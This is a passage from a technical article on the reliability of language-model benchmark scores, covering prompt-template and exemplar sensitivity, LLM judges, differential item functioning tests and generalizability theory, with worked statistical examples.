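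On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under probability scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Under probability scoring, its accuracy went as low as 0.25, the level expected from guessing. The likely reason is the same as for Qwen3-14B. If a template asks for a sentence that begins "I have chosen", the letter probabilities straight after the prompt are a poor predictor of the model's answer.

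Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, Hua and colleagues computed the average rank correlation across all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates gave the same ranking. On GPQA, the order of the models still depended heavily on the template, even when the judge scored the answers.

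The result seems to hold with a different judge and with an older model. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, gave nearly the same averages and ranking stability. For the older Llama 2 7B, switching from probability scoring to the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so probability scoring had missed many answers that the model could give.

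Human graders mostly agreed with the judge, but their marks also showed instability that can't be seen in the averages. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 86% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA this was true of only 52%, so 24 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong at least once. This is a strict criterion, because if each answer had an independent 5% chance of differing from the usual result, only 54% of questions would have the same result all 12 times. But the models always chose the most probable next token, so sampling noise can't explain the changes.

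Adding exemplars can also change which problems a model gets right while barely changing its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 problems were wrong both times, so the result changed on 183 problems, or 14% of the test.

Most of the evidence from Hua and colleagues is about templates. The exception is MATH, where they also changed the exemplars, and four pairs of prompts differed only in their exemplars. The average rank correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with both the judge and an extraction rule that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. The study therefore does not show a judge removing an exemplar effect, since the totals on MATH were already stable. Correctness on individual questions varied more, and human graders found it to be the same under all 12 prompts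 for only 68% of questions.

A judge also can't correct the label biases that Zhao and colleagues describe. If a model labels a positive review "negative" because it copied the last exemplar's label, a good judge will mark the answer wrong.

### Typos and padding in the questions

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion than Hua and colleagues did. It altered the test questions, not the exemplars, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, spaces, enclosing quotation marks or a persona. It tested six open-weight models plus Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

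Their framework separates hard questions from unstable ones. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, D the question and P the version of the prompt. For each model, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is large if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if its answers to the same question change between right and wrong from version to version. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part's share of the total variance. Suppose two models average 80% on 100 questions. One answers the same 80 questions correctly in every version, and the other answers each question correctly in 80% of the versions. Both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the first model's brittleness is 0 and the second's is 1.

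Brittleness was about one half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Guessing probably contributes to these figures. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option whenever the wording changes, and the formula counts this as sensitivity to the prompt. This may partly explain why over half the variance on GPQA came from the prompt versions. The paper instead suggests that many models have become similarly competent at GPQA and MMLU, which is less convincing for GPQA because it is such a hard test.

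The losses in accuracy depend strongly on the kind of change. These are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks without exemplars, in percentage points.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each number is the largest drop caused by any change in its group, so a typical change does less damage. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss across three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The default typo setting is severe, giving each word a 50% chance of being altered. An AI judge concluded that 99.8% of the altered questions it checked were still answerable, and it mostly agreed with human experts,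 but few real users make that many typos.

Each version ran only once, so Romanou and colleagues treat the variance between versions as an upper bound that includes run-to-run noise.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Without exemplars, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or new lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation. With exemplars, it was higher, at 0.73 for padding and 0.95 to 0.96 for the other changes. Exemplars may make rankings somewhat less sensitive to noise in the questions.

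The two studies are compatible, because better scoring can recover a correct answer in an unexpected form but can't help if typos led the model to a wrong answer. It is less clear how much of the loss in *Brittlebench* comes from wrong answers. Its multiple-choice scores rely on the model giving an answer letter, and quotation marks around the prompt might change the form of the reply as well as its content. Having a judge rescore the saved replies would separate the two effects.

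### The judge's own prompt

*JudgeSense* (2026) objects to Hua and colleagues' solution because an evaluator who uses a judge to make scores less sensitive to the test prompt still has to find out how sensitive the judge is to its own prompt. In a very small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same comparisons under two equivalent instructions. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

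A larger experiment on safety found big differences between judge prompts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified the same replies as harmful or not under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm the same way, but some required a claim-by-claim analysis and some gave the judge an expert persona. The table shows the two prompts that produced the lowest and highest rates of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3.

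| Model | Prompt with the lowest rate for DeepSeek V3 | Prompt with the highest rate for DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek V3 would meet a requirement to stay below 20% under one prompt and fail it under the other. Most of the variation came from the wording, not from the persona or the type of analysis. DeepSeek's rate moved by up to 20.1 points even among prompts with the same persona and type of analysis. The ranking was mostly stable, but models with similar rates changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher harmfulness rate than GLM-5 under another of the 12 prompts, at 16.8% to 15.0%.

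How far the average rate moved also depended on the subject of the request. It moved by 39.6 points for copyright, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase does harm, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Hua and colleagues' judge could compare each response with a correct answer, whereas Zhang's judge had to apply a definition. A judge is therefore a safer remedy for tests with an answer key than for evaluations of behaviour.

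None of this work varied the exemplars, but exemplars could affect a judge indirectly. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which judges missed more harmful replies after small changes in style, with the share missed rising by up to 0.24. If an exemplar set makes a model's replies shorter or more formal, a judge may score them differently even when they contain the same information.

### Separating the judge from the answers

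Item response theory can estimate how strict a judge prompt is separately from the quality of the replies. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses the graded response model, which extends the two-parameter model to ratings with several levels:

P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the reply, α is the judge prompt's discrimination, and β_k is the prompt's threshold for giving a rating of at least k. Because θ is the same for every version of the prompt, under this model differences in ratings between versions come from the prompts.

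A verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" needs only one threshold. Let θ be how harmful a reply is, and suppose α = 2. If a new wording lowers the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability that a borderline reply (θ = 0) is judged harmful rises from 27% to 73%. For a clear refusal (θ = −3), it rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The unequal shifts in Zhang's table could therefore have arisen because DeepSeek V3 gave more borderline replies than GPT-4.1, even if the judge treated all developers' models fairly. An analyst could test this by fitting the threshold model to the individual verdicts and checking whether the threshold moves equally for replies from each developer.

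The study tested seven judges with typos, line breaks and synonyms in their prompts. For each version of a prompt, it estimated the spread of quality among texts with the same rating. It counted a judge as consistent if the variation in this spread across versions, relative to its average, was at most 0.1. It also estimated reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between texts, and required at least 0.7. No judge met both limits on every criterion. When judges rated images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. With any one prompt, the judges could separate better images from worse ones, but small edits to the prompt changed how their ratings related to quality.

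More detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step often made the judge models' ratings more consistent. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded, inconsistency fell from 0.28 to 0.01. But for Llama 4 Scout's ratings of coherence, it rose from 0.33 to 0.53, so evaluators have to test these changes on the judge they use.

The graded response model can show that one prompt is stricter than another, but not which is right. If every version of the prompt were too lenient, the error would end up in the quality estimates. Detecting it requires human-graded replies, which Zhang's study lacked. Such replies serve the same purpose as the anchor items that help an evaluator distinguish harder questions from weaker models.

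## Testing which items behave differently under different exemplars

Two exemplar sets can give a model the same total score while making some questions easier and others harder. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis finds such questions by comparing, item by item, how models with equal trait values perform under two exemplar sets, R and S. NCME's *Differential Item Functioning Slides* (2025) distinguish DIF from impact, which is a real difference in the trait between groups. When exemplars change, the counterpart of impact is a change in the models' effective traits.

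### Responses, anchors and matching

The evaluator first records whether each model answers each item correctly under both exemplar sets, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Missing results can distort the comparison. Truong and Koyejo describe results for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, that cover only 88.8% of model-item pairs because older models took earlier, shorter versions of the test. If mostly newer models had taken a test under set S, its items could look easier than they are. The evaluator also needs to rerun some identical prompts to measure how often results change by chance.

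The evaluator next chooses anchor items that the exemplars should not affect. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) may help with this choice. It analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard and placed models and items on a map according to where models did better or worse than expected. Items close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Across four benchmarks, this pattern was stronger when scoring used option letters than when it used option text. Because exemplars can make models favour one letter, the evaluator can test all items with the answer B as a group, which takes fewer tests and gives each test more data.

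When analysts have no independent reason to trust certain items, they often use purification. They start with all items as anchors, remove the ones that seem to shift, and estimate the shifts again. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) ran three rounds of this to find items that behave similarly for different developers' models, and scored each model on items chosen without its own developer's responses. Separating the data this way also makes sense for exemplars, because an item can look stable by chance. An evaluator could choose the anchors using some developers' models and test the other items using the remaining developers' models. Purification still relies on most items being stable, so it can't show which items are stable when half of them shift together.

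Finally, the analyst matches models on the trait, usually by their score on the anchors or on all the other items. This step is still needed when the same models take both sets. If set S lowers performance on every item, comparing each model with itself flags them all, while matching on the anchor score under each set flags only the items that shift relative to the anchors. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) paired each model's answers to the same questionnaire item in Chinese and English. It expressly did not call the differences conventional DIF, because the comparison does not adjust for a latent trait.

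### A Mantel-Haenszel example

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into bands of similar trait value, compares the two exemplar sets within each band, and combines the results. Suppose 60 models take a test under both exemplar sets and do equally well on the anchor items under each. The evaluator divides the models into a weaker and a stronger half by their anchor scores. The results on one other item are as follows.

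| Models | Right under R | Wrong under R | Right under S | Wrong under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weaker | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 30 stronger | 27 | 3 | 21 | 9 |

Call the four counts in a row A, B, C and D, and their total T, which is 60 in both rows. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/T) / Σ(BC/T) = (288/60 + 243/60) / (108/60 + 63/60) = 8.85 / 2.85 ≈ 3.1

Among models of similar trait value, the odds of a right answer are about three times as high under R as under S. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale on which 0 means no difference:

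−2.35 × ln(3.1) ≈ −2.7

The negative sign means the item is harder under S. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) gives the ETS categories as odds ratios. A ratio below 1.5 is negligible, one from 1.5 to 2 is moderate, and one of 2 or more is large. For shifts in the other direction, the limits are the reciprocals of these values. The shift in the example is large.

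The result depends on the anchors. If the anchors had also become harder under S, with an odds ratio of 1.5, the item's own shift would be only 3.1/1.5, or about 2.1, which barely counts as large.

Logistic regression can also detect a shift that varies with the trait:

log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × set + b₃ × score × set

Here "score" is the matching score and "set" is 0 for R and 1 for S. If b₂ is nonzero and b₃ is zero, the item's difficulty has changed, so scalar invariance fails. If b₃ is nonzero, the item separates strong from weak models differently under the two sets, so metric invariance fails.

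Zeinfeld and colleagues used both methods to compare chatbots with people on 62 exam questions. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 46 questions. Logistic regression flagged 20 of the same questions, but each time it gave the opposite answer about which group the question favoured. The two groups did about equally well overall, and on one chemistry question 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were right, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list that question as favouring chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the opposite directions as a disagreement between the methods, but a reversed sign is more likely. Comparing each flag with the raw percentages would catch such an error.

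They also checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen people fifty times per exam, so that any flag had to be false. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged some questions in 8% to 10% of these runs. Logistic regression flagged none on the university entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of runs. Those three had almost no correlation with the rest of the test. The equivalent check for exemplars is to run set R twice and analyse the two batches as if they came from different sets.

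### When the same models take both sets

The usual Mantel-Haenszel significance test treats the 120 results in the example as if they came from 120 different models. It gives a p-value of 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the exemplars had no effect. But the results come from only 60 models, each tested twice, and the table does not show which models' results changed.

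McNemar's test uses only the models whose result on the item changed between the two exemplar sets, because models that were right under both or wrong under both give no information about the direction of the shift. If the exemplars make no difference, a changed result is equally likely to go either way.

| Right only under R | Right only under S | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
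| 21 | 9 | 0.04 |

The first two cases are more plausible, because a model that answers an item correctly under one set of exemplars will usually do so under the other. In those cases, the usual test is too cautious. The documentation for causalfragility-lab's *aiDIF*, a software package for comparing human and AI grading, makes the same point about responses scored twice. The two scores are normally positively correlated, so treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty.

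Mixed-effects logistic regression extends the paired comparison to all items at once. One suitable version for model m, item i and exemplar set s is

log-odds of a right answer = θₘ + vₘᵢ + uₘₛ − βᵢ − γₛ − δᵢₛ

θₘ is the model's trait value and βᵢ the item's usual difficulty. vₘᵢ covers a model's particular strength on one item, such as a fact it happens to know, and uₘₛ covers its own reaction to an exemplar set. γₛ is the shift that a set causes in every item, and δᵢₛ is the additional shift in one item, which is the DIF. The analyst sets δ to zero for the anchors and treats θ, v and u as random effects, meaning as draws from distributions whose spread the data determine. Because θ and v are the same under both sets, the regression takes the pairing into account. Leaving out v would bring back the original error, because the analysis would treat a model's two answers to an item as unrelated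 once it knew the model's general ability.

### Many items at once

An evaluator who tests 100 items at the 5% level should expect about five false flags if the exemplars change nothing. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving 0.0005. Of the three cases above, only the first would still be flagged, and narrowly. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, so an item with a p-value of 0.004 can still be flagged if enough other items also have small p-values.

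Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) set their threshold by simulation in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on 398 HarmBench items. They simulated 5,000 sets of results with no differential item functioning (DIF), recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. They flagged 13 items when they matched models on a single overall score, but only one when they matched models separately within three types of request. An evaluator who compares exemplar sets should therefore try more than one matching score.

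For paired data, the evaluator can get such a limit without simulating answers. A program randomly decides, for each model, whether to swap the labels R and S on all of that model's results. Swapping them together preserves the links between the model's answers. The program then repeats the whole analysis. Over thousands of rounds, the largest statistics show what chance alone can produce.

A shift can have a small p-value and a large odds ratio but still be unimportant. If accuracy on an item falls from 99% to 97%, the odds ratio is about 3.1, the same as in the example, where accuracy falls by 20 percentage points in both bands. Even a 20-point fall on one item lowers the total score on a 50-item test by only 0.4 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore also report each shift in percentage points, along with the combined effect of the flagged items on the total score.

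### PrismEval and DOVE

Most DIF methods compare two conditions at a time, but an evaluator may have dozens of exemplar sets. Estimating every item's shift under every set separately would produce many large shifts by chance. Penalised methods penalise each nonzero shift, which shrinks the weakly supported ones to zero. Lyu, Wang and Xu, in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning Across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, report that in simulations such a method identified the affected items more accurately than existing methods, even with several small groups.

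The closest application to language models is PrismEval, from a 2026 University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*. It treats prompt configurations as the groups in a DIF analysis, where each configuration is a combination of settings, such as an instruction and an order of answer options. PrismEval estimates a general effect for each setting and a random effect for what those general effects leave unexplained in an individual item.

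A random-effects analysis pulls uncertain estimates of item shifts towards zero. The estimated shift in the Mantel-Haenszel example is 1.13 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.46. If true item shifts typically had a standard deviation of 0.3, the analysis would reduce the estimate to about 0.34, because a true shift of 1.13 would be so unusual that chance probably produced much of the estimate.

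The thesis applied PrismEval to five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. A few tasks shifted in difficulty separately from the rest, which the thesis attributes to their ambiguity. This is plausible, since an ambiguous question leaves more room for the prompt to affect how a model interprets it. But with five models, each configuration provides only about five answers per question, so the findings rest on patterns across thousands of configurations. In simulations, the method recovered the correct values when there were enough configurations.

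The data contain little information about exemplars. They come from DOVE, a collection of over 250 million model outputs that Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) built from multiple-choice questions by varying five features of the prompt.

| Feature | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Symbols for the answer options | 6 |
| Separator between options | 7 |
| Order of the options | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
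| Exemplars | 2 (none or five) |

These combine into 6,552 configurations. Only the last feature concerns exemplars, and it compares prompts that have no exemplars with prompts that have five randomly chosen ones. It does not vary their order or compare one chosen set with another. PrismEval's results therefore show that prompts can cause DIF in language models, but they don't measure how often reordering or swapping exemplars causes it.

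Habba and colleagues found that five exemplars made scores less sensitive to the other features, but scores still varied by more than 20 points across prompts on every dataset they plotted for this comparison. Some of the spread in DOVE may come from scoring. One OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks one of four endings for a text, ranged from 1% to 99%. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of 1% suggests a problem with the format or the scoring. Anyone analyzing such data could mistake a failure to read the model's answer for a property of the item.

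### Item parameters across languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* is an example of a larger study of item shifts. It tested 102 models on a set of school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on a translated version of MMLU in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately in every language, then compared how the items ranked.

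On the maths problems, the rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty but only 0.10 for discrimination. Noisy estimates can't explain most of the low figure for discrimination, because the correlation between random halves of the models within one language averaged 0.61. An evaluator could run the same check on exemplar sets, using the agreement between halves under one set as the baseline for the agreement between sets.

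Agreement between rankings differs from DIF. If set S makes every item harder by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If many items are almost equally difficult, tiny shifts can reorder them. The study therefore also tested individual items against their English versions. Its anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. It found significant shifts in 48.3% of the other maths items and 31.8% of the other MMLU items, after limiting the expected share of false flags to 5%. On MMLU, the figure ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average shift in the maths items was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%.

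The percentages are partly a result of using the most stable quarter of items as anchors, which left a larger share of unstable items in the group tested. If none of the 63 maths anchors shifted, about 36% of all 250 problems were affected. The study also used the same data to choose the anchors and test the other items, which could make the anchors look more stable than they are. Because translation rewrites the question itself, these figures are weak evidence of how many items would shift under new exemplars.

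The study used anchors because matching models on overall ability is ill-defined when the language also affects how well they perform. The thesis on PrismEval describes the same problem for prompts, which can change both a task's difficulty and a model's capability at once. So a general shift γₛ in the regression above could equally be a drop in every model's effective trait.

### Few models, related models and extreme items

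An evaluation often covers too few models to test individual items. Even if every changed result on an item goes in the same direction, at least six models' results must change for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. Correcting for 100 items raises that minimum to 12, so an evaluator with 11 models could not flag any item, however large its shift.

Repeating the test with each model does not solve this. Zeinfeld and colleagues ran six chatbots 20 times each and analysed the 120 runs as separate respondents, but runs of the same chatbot tend to give the same answers. If those runs' results on an item correlated at 0.5, all 120 would provide only as much information as about 11 independent runs. The check with randomly chosen people can't detect this correlation, because those people answered independently of each other.

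Models from one developer also often share training data and methods, so 30 models may amount to far fewer independent cases. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of flags in their own comparison. Their simulation doesn't correct for it, because the simulated models share nothing beyond their trait values. An evaluator can allow for families of models by swapping the labels R and S for a whole family at once. This avoids treating related models as independent, but it makes small p-values harder to reach. With six families there are only 64 possible combinations of swaps, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

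Items that nearly all models get right or wrong are also hard to test. If all 30 stronger models were right under both sets, AD and BC would both be zero and that band would add nothing to the odds ratio. Habba and colleagues found questions that a model got right under every prompt and others that it always got wrong. Such questions look invariant, but they might shift for a weaker or stronger model. Stewart and colleagues analysed only one of four candidate datasets because models passed 92% to 94% of the items in the other three. Recording the probability that a model assigns to the right option can reveal shifts that right-or-wrong scores miss, if that probability is a good guide to the model's answer.

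### Showing that a difference is small

Because of these obstacles, a DIF analysis may flag nothing even when exemplars matter a lot. Suppose ten models answer an item under both exemplar sets, and four are correct only under R while one is correct only under S. Accuracy differs by 30 points, but the p-value is 0.38. Stewart and colleagues therefore did not treat their drop from 13 flags to one as evidence that the developers' models behave alike. Matching within a type of request may have hidden real differences.

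To support a claim of invariance, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin. A common version, two one-sided tests, rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how large a shift would change the decision.

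Suppose the margin for single items is 10 points in either direction.

| Models | Right only under R | Right only under S | Difference | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 2 points | −6 to 9 | Yes |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 points | −16 to 16 | No |

The smaller panel shows no difference but still fails, because it could have missed a large one. A margin in odds ratios is harder to meet. To show that a shift is negligible by the ETS limit of 1.5, an evaluator would need about 66 models whose results change, split evenly between the two directions. If a fifth of all models change on an item, the evaluator would have to test about 330 models.

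Most evaluators can test equivalence only for groups of items or for total scores. Suppose 20 models take a full test under both exemplar sets, and the equivalence margin for the average change is set at 1 point. Scores rise by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across models. The 90% interval for the average change runs from −0.3 to 0.9, so the two sets are equivalent for the average score of these models. Yet if the changes are roughly normal, about half of the models moved by more than 1 point. A claim about one model needs an equivalence test on that model's scores, with enough items, reruns and exemplar sets to make the interval narrow.

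## How many exemplar sets a score needs

An evaluator can make a score more precise by adding items, adding exemplar sets or rerunning the same prompts. Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, shows how much each would help. It divides the variance in the results among its possible sources, then calculates how precise an average would be under other designs.

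Suppose several models answer every item under every exemplar set, and each result is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The variance of these results has seven components. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| Component | What it covers | Illustrative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models are better overall | 0.0036 |
| Item | Some items are harder for every model | 0.04 |
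| Set | Some exemplar sets lower every model's score | 0.0004 |
| Model × item | A model does unusually well or badly on certain items | 0.06 |
| Model × set | A set helps or hurts one model more than others | 0.0009 |
| Item × set | A set makes certain items harder for every model (DIF) | 0.01 |
| Residual | Everything else, including run-to-run noise | 0.12 |

The square root of a variance component gives the typical size of its effect. With a model × set variance of 0.0009, changing the exemplars typically moves a model's score by 3 points relative to the other models. This is slightly more than the average spread of 2.25 points that Li and colleagues measured when they swapped exemplar sets.

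### Ten sets or ten times the items

When all models take the same items with the same exemplar sets, a hard item or an unhelpful set lowers every score equally and doesn't affect comparisons. Only the last component and the two interactions with the model cause errors:

Error variance = V(model × item)/items + V(model × set)/sets + V(residual)/(items × sets)

With 300 items and one exemplar set, the three terms are 0.0002, 0.0009 and 0.0004. Their sum is 0.0015, so the standard error is √0.0015, or 3.9 points. The last column of the next table shows how far apart two models' scores must be for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. This distance is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error.

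| Design (illustrative) | Calls per model | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, one set | 300 | 3.9 points | 10.7 points |
| 3,000 items, one set | 3,000 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 300 items, ten sets | 3,000 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 300 items, a fresh set for each | 300 | 2.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 3,000 items, a fresh set for each | 3,000 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |

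Using ten times as many items helps little because the variance due to exemplars stays at 0.0009. Using ten exemplar sets instead reduces it to 0.00009 with the same number of calls. The exact split between items and sets matters less. If every item is run with every set, the best split of 3,000 calls is about 430 items and seven sets, but the standard error is still about 1.8 points, as it is with ten sets.

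An analyst who ignores the exemplar term will be more misled by a large test than by a small one. With 300 items and one exemplar set, the calculated standard error would be 2.4 points when the real one is 3.9, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the right value about 78% of the time. With 3,000 items, the calculated error would be 0.8 points when the real one is 3.1, and coverage would fall to about 38%.

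Drawing a fresh exemplar set for each item, and giving every model the same set for a given item, takes no more compute than using one set throughout. The peculiarities of 300 different sets then largely average out. But because each set appears with only one item, the evaluator can't tell whether a wrong answer was due to the item, the exemplars or chance, and can't estimate how low the score would fall for someone who used one bad set throughout. An evaluator who needs both the averaged score and that estimate can draw fresh sets for most items and run a smaller group of items under the same ten sets.

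### A limit that more items cannot raise

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the same kind of limit in tests scored by AI judges. It covered 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration. Nine judge models rated the systems' replies from 0 to 5, three times each. Judges replace exemplar sets in the formula, so the system × judge variance is divided by the number of judges, not the number of items.

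Anand expressed the limit as a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems:

Coefficient = V(model) / (V(model) + error variance)

In the illustrative example, with one exemplar set, this ratio is 0.71 for 300 items and 0.79 for 3,000 items. With only one set, it cannot exceed 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.0009) = 0.80, however many items the evaluator adds. Ten sets with 300 items give 0.92.

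For items from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Anand found a limit of 0.60 with one judge. Reaching 0.80 with 30 items would have taken 25 judges. These figures include a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. With the same six, the other three item collections had limits above 0.80, so a single judge could be adequate for them.

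How the judges gave their verdicts mattered even more. When they chose the better of two replies instead of rating each separately, they agreed so well about the systems that the limit was 0.986. But in these comparisons a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators have to balance the order of the replies.

The same algebra applies to exemplars, but with different numbers. The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If the models in the example differed by a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 6, the limit with one exemplar set would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, although each score would be as precise as before. Estimating the coefficient well also requires many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a value of 0.251 for five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The standard error is usually more useful because it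 doesn't depend on the differences between the models.

### Comparing a score with a fixed line

A threshold claim needs three more terms, because hard items and unhelpful sets no longer cancel out:

Added error variance = V(item)/items + V(set)/sets + V(item × set)/(items × sets)

With the illustrative variances and 300 items, the standard error rises from 3.9 to 4.5 points with one exemplar set and from 1.8 to 2.3 points with ten. If a model scores 75%, its 95% interval runs from 66% to 84% with one set and from 71% to 79% with ten. Only the ten-set result shows that the model is above 70%.

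An evaluator who tests a single model can't separate the item component from model × item, but a threshold claim doesn't require separating them. The variance between items in the model's results already includes both, and the variance between sets likewise includes both the set component and model × set. Estimating the variance between sets takes at least two sets, and far more for a good estimate. If set effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value with three sets, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

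The item terms, including model × item, disappear if the claim concerns only the items on the test. A benchmark score can describe performance on those items alone or on all similar items, and the second claim is less certain. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed how easily an analyst can confuse the two. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems under each of two prompt templates. Treating a model's 495 runs under one template as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate.

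### Why some prompts have to run twice

The residual combines run-to-run noise with a three-way interaction, in which a particular exemplar set changes a particular model's answer to a particular item. The two cannot be separated if each prompt is run only once. For example, a model that answers an item correctly with exemplar set R and incorrectly with set S might also have answered it incorrectly on a second run with R.

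Total scores have the same problem. Suppose run-to-run noise has a variance of 0.05 per item. On a test of 500 items, the difference between two runs of identical prompts then has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points between two exemplar sets is weak evidence that the exemplars affected the score. Results for individual items help because they show how much of the gap could come from scattered changes in the answers. But only reruns can reveal something that shifts a whole run, such as a change in how the provider serves the model.

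With several runs per prompt, the last term of the error variance splits in two:

V(model × item × set)/(items × sets) + V(noise)/(items × sets × runs)

Rerunning the same exemplar set reduces only the second part. Even if the whole residual of 0.12 were noise, running one set ten times on 300 items would lower the standard error only from 3.9 to 3.4 points, while using ten sets would lower it to 1.8.

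Zhou and colleagues measured how little repetition can achieve. For one model, the variance of the score is

(V(between problems) + V(noise)/runs)/problems

Unlimited reruns would remove the noise and leave only the first part of the variance. For the median model, this would divide the variance by 1.34 and make the interval 14% narrower. For the model with the most noise, the interval would shrink by 23%. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so most reruns repeated a known result. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would probably produce more noise for reruns to remove. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to measure the noise, for which two or three runs are enough.

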